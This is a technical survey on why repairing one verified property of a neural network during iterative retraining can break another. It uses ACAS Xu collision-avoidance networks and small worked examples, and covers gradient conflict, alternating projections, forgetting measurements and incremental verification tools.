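# Regression of repaired properties in iterative neural network retraining

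## The retraining loop and what counts as a regression

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on example data, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. In safety-critical uses, engineers want guarantees, so they write requirements that must hold over whole ranges of inputs and check the network against them with mathematical tools. When a check fails, they retrain the network on the input that failed and check again, which can take many passes. Each pass changes weights that affect all of the network's behaviour, so a later repair can bring back a fault that an earlier one removed. Software engineers call this a regression, which is when a change breaks something that used to work.

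### The ACAS Xu networks

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the position and speed of another aircraft (the intruder) and issues a steering advisory for its own aircraft (the ownship). Early versions kept the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposed replacement, an array of 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

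Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), so there are 45 networks. For example, N₂,₉ is used when the previous advisory was "weak left" and 100 seconds remain.

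Earlier certification work ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. That is a finite sample from a continuous space, and a bad advisory can sit between the samples. So Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements that must hold at every point of some region. The second one concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. It covers every input with

- a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres),
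- an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second,
- an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second,

and any values of the two angles. For all of these, the score for clear of conflict must not be the highest of the five. In other words, "carry on" must never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow.

### Properties, counterexamples and the tools that look for them

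*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives definitions that fit this example and most others. A *property* consists of an input set X and an output set Y, and a network N satisfies it if N(x) is in Y for every x in X. A *specification* is the list of all properties that the network must satisfy at once. The specification for N₂,₉ consists of properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. A *counterexample* is an input in X whose output is outside Y.

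Searching for counterexamples is easier with a number than with a yes or no. The *satisfaction value* f(y) is zero or more when the output y lies in Y, and negative when it does not. For property 2, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, take the highest of the four turning scores and subtract the clear-of-conflict score. If those two numbers are 35 and 20, the value is 15 and the property holds at that input with a *margin* of 15. Swap them and the value is −15, a violation. Property 1 has the same input set but caps the clear-of-conflict score at 1,500, so its satisfaction value is 1,500 minus that score. Whether a property holds then comes down to its worst input:

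N satisfies the property ⇔ min { f(N(x)) : x ∈ X } ≥ 0

This follows from the definition of f. It reduces infinitely many conditions, one per input, to a single minimum. Finding that minimum is hard because each of the 300 hidden units can add a bend to the function, and a search can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one.

A *falsifier* is a fast search for negative values. Finding one shows that the property fails, but finding none doesn't show that it holds. A *verifier* can prove that there are no negative values anywhere in the input set, and a complete verifier also finds a counterexample whenever one exists, given enough time. Boetius and colleagues use the term only for complete tools. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, also use it for tools that are sound but incomplete. Any region that passes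 such a tool is safe, but some safe regions may not pass. The wider usage is more practical, since even a complete tool behaves like an incomplete one when it runs out of time.

Verification time is mostly no longer a problem for networks this small. In 2017 Katz and colleagues needed about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 on 41 of the 45 networks, and timed out on the other four. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 186 ACAS Xu instances, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the remaining six on one network each. Every tool had 116 seconds per instance, and three tools settled all 186. The property held in 139 instances and was violated in 47.

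A counterexample shows that the network and the written requirement disagree, and sometimes the requirement is wrong. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated property 2, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8, however, requires N₂,₉, in a certain region, to either output "clear of conflict" or stay with "weak left", and the counterexample to it revealed a real discrepancy with the lookup table. The discrepancy had also appeared in simulations, and the plan was to fix it by retraining.

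### One round of the loop

A *round* consists of checking the network, collecting the counterexamples and retraining. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues start the check with a falsifier because it is cheap. Retraining resumes from the current weights and combines the original task with a penalty for violating the collected counterexamples. Then the falsifier runs again. Only when it comes back empty does the verifier run, and if the verifier turns up a counterexample that the falsifier missed, the network goes back for more training. Of 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, 28 ended with a proof, six hit the three-hour limit, and two ended with the verifier returning "unknown". (33 of the 36 concerned property 2, so they test the method more than they improve the aircraft.)

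The repaired networks chose the same advisory as the originals on a median of 99.5% of uniformly sampled inputs. This is a good result for the ordinary task, but it is almost no evidence about the properties. The region that property 2 covers is about one five-thousandth of the input space, measured against the input ranges of property 7, the widest of the ten. The 0.5% of inputs where the two networks disagree is about 25 times as large as that region, so a network could lose property 2 entirely and the agreement figure would barely change.

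### Telling four events apart

Suppose the check after some later round turns up bad news. What the news means depends on what earlier rounds had established.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use a network that is small enough to work through by hand:

N(x) = −max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7) + 2

The property is that N(x) ≤ 0 whenever x ≤ 0, so the satisfaction value is −N(x). The original network outputs 10 at x = −3, which is a counterexample. Suppose the paper's network goes through two invented rounds of retraining. The first changes the 5 to 0, which lowers the output at −3 to 0, just enough to satisfy the property there. But the output at −5 is 2, so the checker returns −5, a new counterexample of the kind the loop exists to work through. This is not a regression, because the property was never fully repaired. The output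 at −5 has improved from 42 in the original network.

The second round retrains on −5 and, say, changes 2x + 8 to −2x − 7. The output at −5 is now −1, which satisfies the property, but the output at −3 is 2, which violates it. A *point regression* occurs when the network again violates the property at a counterexample that an earlier round removed, as it does here at −3. Detecting one requires evaluating the network once at the stored counterexample, without a verifier.

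Very close to zero, it can be unclear whether a violation is real, since two programs running the same network may round differently. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 competition's rule for such cases. The input must lie exactly within the input set. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result does not refute another tool's proof. A retraining loop needs a similar rule, or it will log rounding errors as regressions.

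A *property regression* occurs when a verifier proved the property in an earlier round and there is now a counterexample somewhere in its input set. Suppose that a verifier has proved property 2 for N₂,₉ and the next round repairs property 8. Property 2 covers intruders flying at up to 60 feet per second and property 8 covers those flying at 600 or more, so no input belongs to both. The update can still shift the scores for slow, distant intruders far enough to push one satisfaction value below zero. This may happen at an input that no earlier round has seen, so every remembered counterexample can pass even though property 2 no longer holds. If repairing property 2 then breaks property 8 again, and the two keep alternating, the loop *oscillates*. A counterexample can also return without a property regression, as in the small example above, where no verifier had ever proved the property.

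Finally, the verifier may return "unknown" or run out of time on a property that it proved before. This loses the proof without showing a violation, and the property may well still hold. Such inconclusive results were common in the competition. The tool NNV found all 47 ACAS Xu violations but had no answer on nine of the 139 properties that hold. On a set of 60 image-classification problems, many of them chosen for their difficulty, the best tool settled 38.

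New weights can stop a verifier from proving a property it proved before, even when the network's behaviour hasn't changed. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to verify. An "unknown" result therefore depends partly on the tool and its time limit. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues note that a longer timeout in their verifier could avoid their two "unknown" results. One of these was for property 7 on N₁,₉, the same pairing on which the 2017 tool timed out.

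Someone deciding whether to deploy the network should probably not deploy it if the verifier finds a violation or can no longer prove the property. The two results call for different next steps in the retraining loop. A violation provides an input to retrain on. When the verifier returns "unknown", there is no such input, so the sensible response is to give it more time or use a stronger verifier.

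### Where the problem comes from

The retraining loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do. In 2006, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues proposed counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A synthesiser produces a candidate program that is right on all the examples collected so far, a checker searches for an input where the candidate fails, and that input joins the collection. Every new candidate must be right on the whole collection, so an old counterexample cannot return. Each failed check therefore adds a new input, and the process must end if there are only finitely many inputs. Boetius and colleagues note that this termination result does not carry over to networks, whose inputs are real numbers. A more important difference for regressions is that a retrained network will probably be right on past counterexamples but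 is not guaranteed to be. Zavatteri and colleagues apply the method to networks by correcting the output at each counterexample, in their example from (−3, 10) to (−3, 0), and adding the corrected pair and some samples around it to the training data. But training lowers an average error over all the data, and that average can be low even if the network gets one particular pair wrong. Formal repair solves this problem in theory by making each past counterexample a constraint on the new weights.

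The other ancestor is *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to abruptly lose what it has learned when it learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff followed in 1990. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on sums that involve the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on sums with two, and its accuracy on the first set collapsed almost at once. Lu and colleagues connect this with repair, using the example of a hospital robot that responds too slowly to alarms when it is in the kitchen. Retraining may fix that problem but spoil trips from the living room that used to go well. They also write that the repair literature had yet to discuss preserving correct behaviour, which isn't quite right, because *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) already required a repair to fix a counterexample while keeping the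 network's original safety guarantees. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with forgetting is limited, because research on forgetting mostly studies networks that move from one task to another, whereas in repair the task stays the same. Repair also has the advantage of a written specification of what the network must not lose, and anyone can check the network against it after every round.

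## Why repairing one property can break another

### What a small step does to another property

Suppose a network satisfies property A at some input x, and the next round retrains it to fix a violation of property B. Call the network's weights θ, and let s_A(θ) be the satisfaction value of A at x. Since A holds there, s_A(θ) is also A's margin at x. The gradient ∇s_A lists how fast s_A rises as each weight increases. If retraining changes the weights by a small step δ, then

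s_A(θ + δ) ≈ s_A(θ) + ∇s_A(θ) · δ

The last term is an inner product, the sum of each weight's rate multiplied by that weight's change. A negative sum reduces the margin. If the reduction is larger than the original margin, the network now violates A at x.

The simplest repair of B moves the weights along B's gradient, so δ = η∇s_B for some small positive η. B then gains η‖∇s_B‖² and A changes by η(∇s_A · ∇s_B), so the effect on A depends on the angle between the two gradients. Below 90 degrees, repairing B also helps A. At 90 degrees, a small step barely changes A, and beyond 90 degrees it harms A. People who train one network on several tasks usually express this with the cosine of the angle. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) credits Tianhe Yu and colleagues (2020) with the usual definition of conflicting gradients as those whose cosine is negative.

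Repairing one property can break another even if they have no inputs in common, as with properties 2 and 8 of N₂,₉, because both depend on the same weights. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason that fixing faults one by one leads to forgetting. Two inputs interfere less if they switch on different hidden units of the form max(0, …), because a unit that is switched off at an input contributes nothing to the gradient there.

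A property that covers a set of inputs is harder to preserve than behavior on a single input, because each input in the set has its own margin and gradient. The input with the smallest margin isn't always the first to fail, since another input with a larger margin may have a gradient that conflicts more with the repair.

The formula is also only an approximation. After its first invented round, the small network from the previous section computes −max(0, 2x + 8) + 2 and just satisfies its property at x = −3. The second round changes 2x + 8 to −2x − 7. According to the gradient, the satisfaction value at −3 should fall from 0 to −3. It falls only to −2, because the hidden unit switches off partway through the change and the rest of the change has no effect at that input. As is typical of a large step, the gradient gives the correct direction of the change but the wrong size.

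### Why repairs leave so little margin

A property that holds by a smaller margin is easier to break, and the usual repair method leaves hardly any margin. For each counterexample, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss equal to max(0, −s) times an adjustable weight, where s is the satisfaction value. If s is −15, the penalty is 15 times the weight, and training can lower it by raising s. Once s reaches zero, the penalty is zero whether s is 0.001 or 15, so it no longer pushes s higher.

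The rest of the loss, which rewards performance on the original task, is still active at that point and may well pull the network back towards its old behaviour, since training on that task produced the violation. So a repaired counterexample tends to end up close to the boundary, and its margin is often just the amount by which the last training step overshot. Even a mild conflict with the next repair can then bring the violation back.

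One remedy is to train the network to satisfy each property with a margin to spare. With the penalty max(0, m − s), training keeps increasing the margin s until it reaches m. Lu and colleagues work with controllers, where a requirement concerns a whole trajectory, and they measure the margin with a robustness score that rises as the trajectory gets further from failing. However, a larger margin leaves less freedom for the original task and the other properties, and if m is too large, two properties that could otherwise hold together no longer can.

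### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all this has one input and two weights: f(x) = wx + b, starting from w = b = 0. Property A requires f(2) ≥ 1 and property B requires f(1) ≤ 0. Each property covers a single input, so one evaluation is enough to verify it. The satisfaction values and their gradients with respect to (w, b) are

- s_A = 2w + b − 1, with gradient (2, 1)
- s_B = −w − b, with gradient (−1, −1)

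The inner product of the gradients is −3, so the properties conflict. At the start, A falls short by 1 and B holds with no margin.

Each repair is the smallest change to (w, b) that makes the broken property hold, and it runs along that property's gradient. A step of t·(2, 1) raises s_A by 5t, so raising it by 1 takes t = 0.2 and moves the weights to (0.4, 0.2). This makes f(1) 0.6, which breaks B. A step of t·(−1, −1) raises s_B by 2t, so repairing B takes t = 0.3 and moves the weights to (0.1, −0.1). But f(2) is then 0.1, so A fails again.

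| Last repair | Weights (w, b) | s_A | s_B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| A | (0.4, 0.2) | 0 | −0.6 |
| B | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.9 | 0 |
| A | (0.46, 0.08) | 0 | −0.54 |
| B | (0.19, −0.19) | −0.81 | 0 |

Each pair of repairs multiplies A's shortfall by 0.9. If A falls short by a, repairing it costs B 0.6a, and winning that back for B costs A 0.9a. For any two linear requirements that keep breaking each other in this way, the factor is

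(∇s_A · ∇s_B)² / (‖∇s_A‖² ‖∇s_B‖²)

Each pair of repairs multiplies the shortfall by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, here 9/(5 × 2) = 0.9. After n pairs the shortfall is 0.9ⁿ, which takes 44 pairs to fall below 0.01 and never reaches zero. A strict checker would therefore report a violation after every repair, even though a network that satisfies both properties exists.

That network is f(x) = x − 1, with weights (1, −1). Solving for both properties at once finds it immediately, because it is the closest network to (0, 0) that satisfies both. The change has length 1.41, about three times the length of the first repair of A. Each separate repair makes the smallest change that reaches its own property's boundary, and that change mostly moves the weights away from the region where the other property holds.

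Adding a margin to each repair ends the alternation. If every repair aims for a satisfaction value of 0.1 instead of 0, the 21st repair of A leaves B satisfied by about 0.008, and both properties hold after 41 repairs in total. This is still a poor way to find (1, −1) or a point near it.

Some pairs of requirements on the same two weights can be repaired without interference. Let A require f(1) ≥ 1 and B require f(−1) ≤ −1. The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Repairing A gives (0.5, 0.5), which leaves f(−1) unchanged, so B is still violated by the same amount. Repairing B then gives (1, 0), and A still holds. Both properties depend on both weights, which makes interference possible, but the gradients determine whether it happens.

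If A instead requires f(1) ≥ 1 and B requires f(1) ≤ 0, no network can satisfy both. Repairing A gives (0.5, 0.5), repairing B gives (0, 0), and the weights alternate between these two points indefinitely. The squared cosine is 1, so the violations don't shrink. This can be hard to distinguish from a compatible pair with a squared cosine of 0.999 from the retraining results alone, so it is worth testing separately whether the properties are compatible.

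### Alternating projections

The weights (w, b) that satisfy one of these requirements fill a half-plane. The smallest repair is a projection onto that half-plane, which moves the current weights to its nearest point. Repairing two properties in turn is the method of alternating projections, which John von Neumann studied in the early 1930s for lines, planes and their higher-dimensional versions.

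*Proximity maps for convex sets* (Cheney and Goldstein, 1959) proves that alternating projections between two closed convex sets converge if one set is bounded or both have finitely many flat sides, as half-planes do. A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. The limit is a point of one set that is as near as possible to the other. If the sets intersect, this point lies in both, as (1, −1) does in the first example. If they don't, the projections converge to a closest pair, with one point in each set. In the incompatible example, these points are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), about 0.71 apart.

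Behling, Bello-Cruz and Santos (2020), in *Infeasibility and error bound imply finite convergence of alternating projections*, show that if a hyperplane and a set with finitely many flat sides don't meet, alternating projections reach a closest pair of points after finitely many steps, and after fewer steps the further apart the sets are. So alternating between incompatible requirements can quickly settle into exact repetition, while alternating between compatible ones may approach a solution without ever reaching it. Two curved sets can also get ever closer to each other without having a closest pair, in which case the projected points go off to infinity.

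The step lengths give some information about which case applies. *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018) presents a theorem of Kopecká and Reich showing that the step lengths converge to the distance between the two sets, whether or not the sets meet. The distance is therefore zero if the steps shrink towards zero, and there is no common solution if they level off at a positive length. After a finite number of rounds, slow shrinking can look the same as levelling off.

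According to Behling and colleagues, Aronszajn derived the squared cosine in 1950 as the convergence rate for two subspaces, and Kayalar and Weinert proved in 1988 that no better general rate exists.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study linear models with more weights than they need. Training such a model fully on one task after another amounts to a sequence of projections. Suppose some setting of the weights solves both of two tasks. Then training on the second never worsens performance on the first, whatever the target values, if and only if every angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. Intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after one pass through the tasks, but small angles cause the most after many passes because the model converges so slowly.

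That work concerns exact target values. Properties are inequalities, and the closer match is Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*. Each task there is a list of linear inequalities on the weights. Training starts from the previous weights, with a very weak penalty for moving away from them, and in the limit it finds weights that point in the same direction as those from the smallest-change repairs above. Several of the results bear directly on a repair loop, as long as everything stays linear and the tasks are compatible:

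- No repair increases the distance to the set of joint solutions. In the two-weight example the distance falls from 1.41 to 1.34 to 1.27, even though one property is broken at every stage. A regression can therefore be part of steady progress.
- Convergence depends on coming back to earlier tasks. The paper constructs sequences of compatible tasks, each visited only once, on which forgetting stays close to its maximum however many tasks there are. A loop that handles each counterexample once and then drops it is in much the same position.
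- The joint solution that the loop reaches may not be the smallest one. Starting from zero, it can be up to twice as long as the smallest.

Expected forgetting in linear regression also falls towards zero when the tasks come up at random instead of in a fixed order. The 2022 bound on this forgetting grew with the number of weights, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) removes that dependence. After k projections, expected forgetting is at most a constant times the squared initial distance from a joint solution, divided by k.

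### Where deep networks differ

None of these guarantees extends to deep networks in general, because the set of weights that satisfies a property is usually not convex. For example, let f(x) = u·v·x be a two-layer network with one weight per layer, and require f(1) ≥ 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy this, but their midpoint (0, 0) doesn't, because the output there is always 0. The gradient of f(1) is (v, u), which changes with the weights and is zero at (0, 0). So a cosine measured in one round may be wrong in the next, and training that starts from (0, 0) doesn't change the weights.

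Some convergence theorems cover sets that aren't convex, but they require strong conditions. *A Note on the Finite Convergence of Alternating Projections* (2020) restates one that guarantees convergence to a common point if the two sets cross at a definite angle there and the method starts close enough to it. Someone repairing a network will rarely know whether either condition holds. Without such conditions, the method can fail even in the plane, where Heinz Bauschke and Dominikus Noll constructed two sets in 2013 for which alternating projections keep drifting along a continuum of points instead of settling on one. Their sets consist of infinitely many convex pieces, and they proved that finitely many can't produce this behaviour, so it may matter more in theory than in practice.

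Retraining isn't a projection either, because nothing makes it find the nearest acceptable weights. It stops when the checks pass or the time runs out, and the task loss also affects how the weights change. It uses only a few counterexamples, whereas a property imposes a condition at every input in a region. Evron and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that results on linear regression apply to deep networks in the "neural kernel regime", where networks are so wide that their gradients hardly change during training. A network with 300 hidden units, like those in ACAS Xu, is probably too narrow to be in this regime.

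For deep networks, the account holds only for a single small step. Experiments are needed to determine how much it explains over a full training run.

### Measurements in trained networks

The best recent measurements come from language models, where the goal is to preserve correct answers rather than verified properties. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen and Llama models, with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, on questions from four benchmarks. They then trained each model on the questions it had got wrong and checked which correct answers it lost. The losses were large, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest Qwen model learned 168 new answers but forgot 188 old ones.

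Yang and colleagues also computed, for each question that a model had answered correctly, the inner product between its gradient and the gradient of the new training data. Among the questions where this was negative, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. For the same model on MMLU, training turned 137 correct answers wrong in the first group (48.9%) and 4 in the second (1.4%). The first group lost more correct answers in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, although the difference was only 32 against 28 for a Llama model on medical questions.

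This is good evidence for the gradient account, but about half of the answers in that most negative third survived. One likely reason is margin, which the comparison leaves out. A model that strongly prefers the right answer can take more harm before it switches to a wrong one. The conflict was also spread over the whole network. In the same case, about 52% of the weights contributed to forgetting and 48% counteracted it, and the harmful contributions added up to 2.7 times the helpful ones.

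The strength of the conflict depends on the two goals. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports consistently positive and fairly high cosines between gradients for different wordings of the same task. Unlearning, by contrast, tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest, so some conflict is built in. *AIM* (2026) measured this conflict in the image-processing part of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles pictures and text. The average cosine between gradients for images to forget and images to retain was about −0.12, and it was more negative in the later layers. This conflict is much weaker than the −0.95 in the two-weight example. If the gradients are equally long, each unit of improvement on one goal worsens the other by 0.12 units, but these losses add up over many steps if nothing corrects them.

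*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied how much two tasks conflicted in small simulated circuits that learn by adjusting their resistors. The second task ranged from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. As the tasks moved apart, their gradients became more opposed and forgetting increased. Between these extremes, the cosine between the gradients was erratic, partly because one gradient can be tiny near a compromise between the tasks. The cosine doesn't show the gradients' lengths, so these are worth recording as well.

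*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of margin. Su and Zhang fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on new facts and tracked up to 64 old facts in each experiment. They defined a fact's margin as the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, which works like a satisfaction value. They made small changes to the weights at the start of a run and compared the resulting margins with a first-order prediction. The correlation was at least 0.974 at the lowest learning rate. However, they also preregistered five predictions of forgetting based on the same first-order model, and all five failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest they had used to check the first-order prediction.

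Su and Zhang looked for facts on which the first-order account could still be trusted. For each fact, they estimated how much its sensitivity to weight changes shifted over a run, and converted that shift into the same units as the margin. Where the margin was larger than the shift, no model forgot the fact in any of 44,976 checks, each covering one fact in one run. Only 31% of the facts met this condition, and most of the others were not forgotten either, so the rule is cautious. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern after seeing much of the data. The results of two follow-up studies fit the pattern, but they included only three failures of the simpler bound, too few to confirm it.

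This suggests that no fixed margin is safe for a repair loop. The margin needed depends on how far the next round moves the weights and how much the gradients change along the way. The training algorithm also matters. Su and Zhang used plain gradient descent on small batches, with runs of 40 or 80 steps. Under Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the effect of a small change stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps.

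## Checking for regressions after each round

A proof that a network satisfies a property applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply, even for properties that the round didn't try to repair. Proving every property again is usually the slowest check, and that time is wasted if a faster check would have shown that the network needs another round.

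### Three checks in order of cost

The check that takes the least compute is running every stored counterexample through the new network, which catches any point regression. Passing all of them is weak evidence about other inputs, particularly if the loop also trains on its stored counterexamples, because that training pushes the network to be right on exactly these inputs.

Next, a falsifier searches the input set of every property, including those the last round did not target. A common kind starts from several inputs and follows the gradient towards lower satisfaction values. Counterexamples from earlier rounds are sensible starting points because a returning violation may well be near its old location. Boetius and colleagues found that falsifiers can make repair considerably faster.

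If the falsifier finds nothing, the verifier checks every property on the same final weights. Rounding the weights to fewer bits for deployment produces a different network, so the verifier should run on the rounded one. Storing a checksum of the weights with each result makes it easy to confirm later that all the results came from the same network.

Once any check finds a violation, the remaining checks can wait until after the next retraining. This saves time, but a property that regressed in round 3 may go unnoticed until round 9, when it is harder to tell which update caused the regression. For small networks, the time saved is hardly worth that risk. N₂,₉ has five properties, and at the 2026 competition's limit of 116 seconds each, verifying all of them takes less than ten minutes. For larger networks, a reasonable compromise is to run the two faster checks every round and the verifier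 every few rounds, and always before stopping.

The verifier also doesn't need to find the worst violation. Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that stop at the first counterexample with verifiers that search for the most serious one. The thorough search often led to fewer rounds, but stopping early consistently made repair faster on ACAS Xu networks and an image classifier.

### How a loop can stop with a broken property

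A loop that repairs properties one at a time may check each property only right after repairing it. On the two-weight network from the previous section, repairing A breaks B and repairing B breaks A. Such a loop repairs A and confirms that it holds, does the same for B, and then stops because both checks passed. But the loop checked A before repairing B, and on the final weights A falls short by 0.9, almost as much as at the start.

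A better stopping rule counts how many properties in a row have passed since retraining last changed the weights, and lets the loop stop only when that count reaches the total number of properties. In this example, the loop would correctly never stop by itself, but a limit on the number of rounds can end the run and report failure.

In *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) tested how repairing one property affects others. They used three existing methods to repair property 2 on five ACAS Xu networks, then ran verification on properties 1, 3 and 4 of each repaired network, for a total of 15 checks per method.

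| Method | Networks where property 2 held afterwards | Other properties violated | No answer within 20,000 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARE | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| PRDNN | 2 of 5 | 8 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| ART | 5 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

CARE looks for the weights that cause a fault and changes them, PRDNN turns repair into a linear optimisation problem, and ART trains the network on an abstraction of the whole input set. The ART results show that regressions aren't inevitable, although five networks are a small sample. On one of the two networks where PRDNN repaired property 2, it left properties 3 and 4 violated, which a check of property 2 alone would have missed.

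### A record by property and round

A table with one row per property and one column per round makes regressions easy to see. The table below is an invented example. Each column gives the results of the check at the start of a round, so round 1 shows the original network and round 5 shows the network after four retrainings. "Holds" means the verifier proved the property. "Fails" means a check found a counterexample, and the number in brackets is the lowest satisfaction value found. The loop stores three new counterexamples for each failing property.

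| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property A | fails (−12) | holds | fails (−7) | holds | fails (−4) |
| Property B | holds | fails (−6) | holds | fails (−3) | holds |
| Property C | fails (−20) | fails (−14) | fails (−15) | fails (−14) | fails (−15) |
| Property D | holds | holds | holds | unknown | unknown |
| Stored counterexamples that fail again | none stored | 0 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 18 | 2 of 24 |

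Property B regresses in round 2. All six stored counterexamples pass at that point because they come from properties A and C, so only the falsifier or the verifier could have detected the regression.

From then on A and B oscillate, with exactly one holding in each round. The violations shrink, which in the linear case would suggest that A and B are compatible and the loop is slowly approaching a common solution. For a deep network this is only a hint, but it is a good reason to try repairing them together.

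Property C has never held, so it can't have regressed. It improved at first but has stayed at about −15 since. It may conflict with another property, the network may be too small, or the requirement may be wrong. More rounds of the same kind are unlikely to help.

Property D loses its proof in round 4, but no check has found a violation.

The total number of properties that hold is 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. It doesn't change over the first three rounds, even though B regresses in round 2 and A in round 3, so the total alone is a poor measure of regression. A better one is the *property loss rate*:

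property loss rate = (properties proved at the last check but not now) / (properties proved at the last check)

In round 4 this is 2 out of 2, since B has a counterexample and D is unknown. These two kinds of loss are best reported separately. For example, if all 15 other properties held before the CARE repairs, CARE lost 40% of them to violations and 20% to missing answers.

The rate describes a single update. In round 5 it is 1 out of 1, for A, and D no longer counts because it had already lost its proof. To judge the final network, one should instead count how many of the properties ever proved can no longer be proved. Here that is two out of three, since the verifier can still prove B but not A or D.

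### Reusing earlier proofs

Much of an old proof may still be useful after a small change to the weights. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the satisfaction value over the whole input set. If the bound is at least zero, the property holds. If it is negative, the bound may be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, for example one where a certain hidden unit is on and one where it is off, and bounds each. A finished proof is a tree of cases in which every final case, or leaf, has a bound of at least zero.

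*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts from the old tree of case splits. It drops splits that helped little the first time and recomputes the bounds of the remaining leaves on the new weights. In a small worked example, this reduced the number of bound computations from nine to three. The cases cover every input whatever the weights are, so reusing the tree may waste time but can't produce a false proof.

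IVAN was on average 3.8 times as fast as an ordinary verifier on ACAS Xu and 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers. In its best case it took 1.73 seconds instead of 75.54. But the weight changes in these tests came from rounding to 16 or 8 bits, not from retraining. Ugare and colleagues also tried random changes to every weight in five image classifiers. IVAN was still faster on all five when the changes were 2%, but at 10% it was slower on four, and on one of these it took almost twice as long as verifying from scratch.

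They also proved how much change an old tree can tolerate when only the last layer changes. Write the satisfaction value as C·y, where y is the network's output and C is a fixed vector. The old tree is still sufficient if

‖E‖ ≤ LB / (‖C‖ · η)

where E holds the changes to the last layer's weights, LB is the lower bound that the old proof reached, and η is the greatest possible length of the vector that enters the last layer. The condition works because the change can shift C·y by at most ‖C‖·‖E‖·η. Suppose the property compares two scores, so that ‖C‖ = √2, and η is 50. A lower bound of 15 then allows a change of size 0.21, but a lower bound of 0.5 allows only 0.007. Since repaired properties tend to hold by a small margin, their proofs are probably the hardest to carry over to the next round. Properties that always held comfortably are better candidates.

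Yang, Chi and colleagues built a similar tool, DeepInc, on top of a different verifier. They changed the weights of five ACAS Xu networks at random by up to 5%. DeepInc was faster than the ordinary verifier in 81% of cases and took about half the total time. Roughly 86 to 89% of the old leaves still had a quick proof on the new weights. The speedup was largest for properties that failed both before and after the change. When DeepInc found a counterexample faster, the new counterexample was in the same branch as the old one over 90% of the time, which supports starting a falsifier from old counterexamples. When DeepInc was slower, the new counterexample was always in a different branch.

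None of these random changes altered the result for any property, so the experiments include no regressions. The speed-up may well be smaller for a regression, because there is no old counterexample to search near and at least one leaf of the old proof can no longer be proved.

In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) ran the closest test to a retraining loop. They took a network that steers a small model car and fine-tuned it four times in succession, changing it slightly each time. Their proof, an early form of certificate, records for each layer a set S_i that contains every value the layer can produce. After retraining, it is enough to check that each new layer still maps S_(i−1) into S_i and that the last layer's outputs are safe. Each check involves only one layer, so they can all run in parallel. Counting only the slowest of these parallel checks,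 the recheck took between 4 and 38% of the original time.

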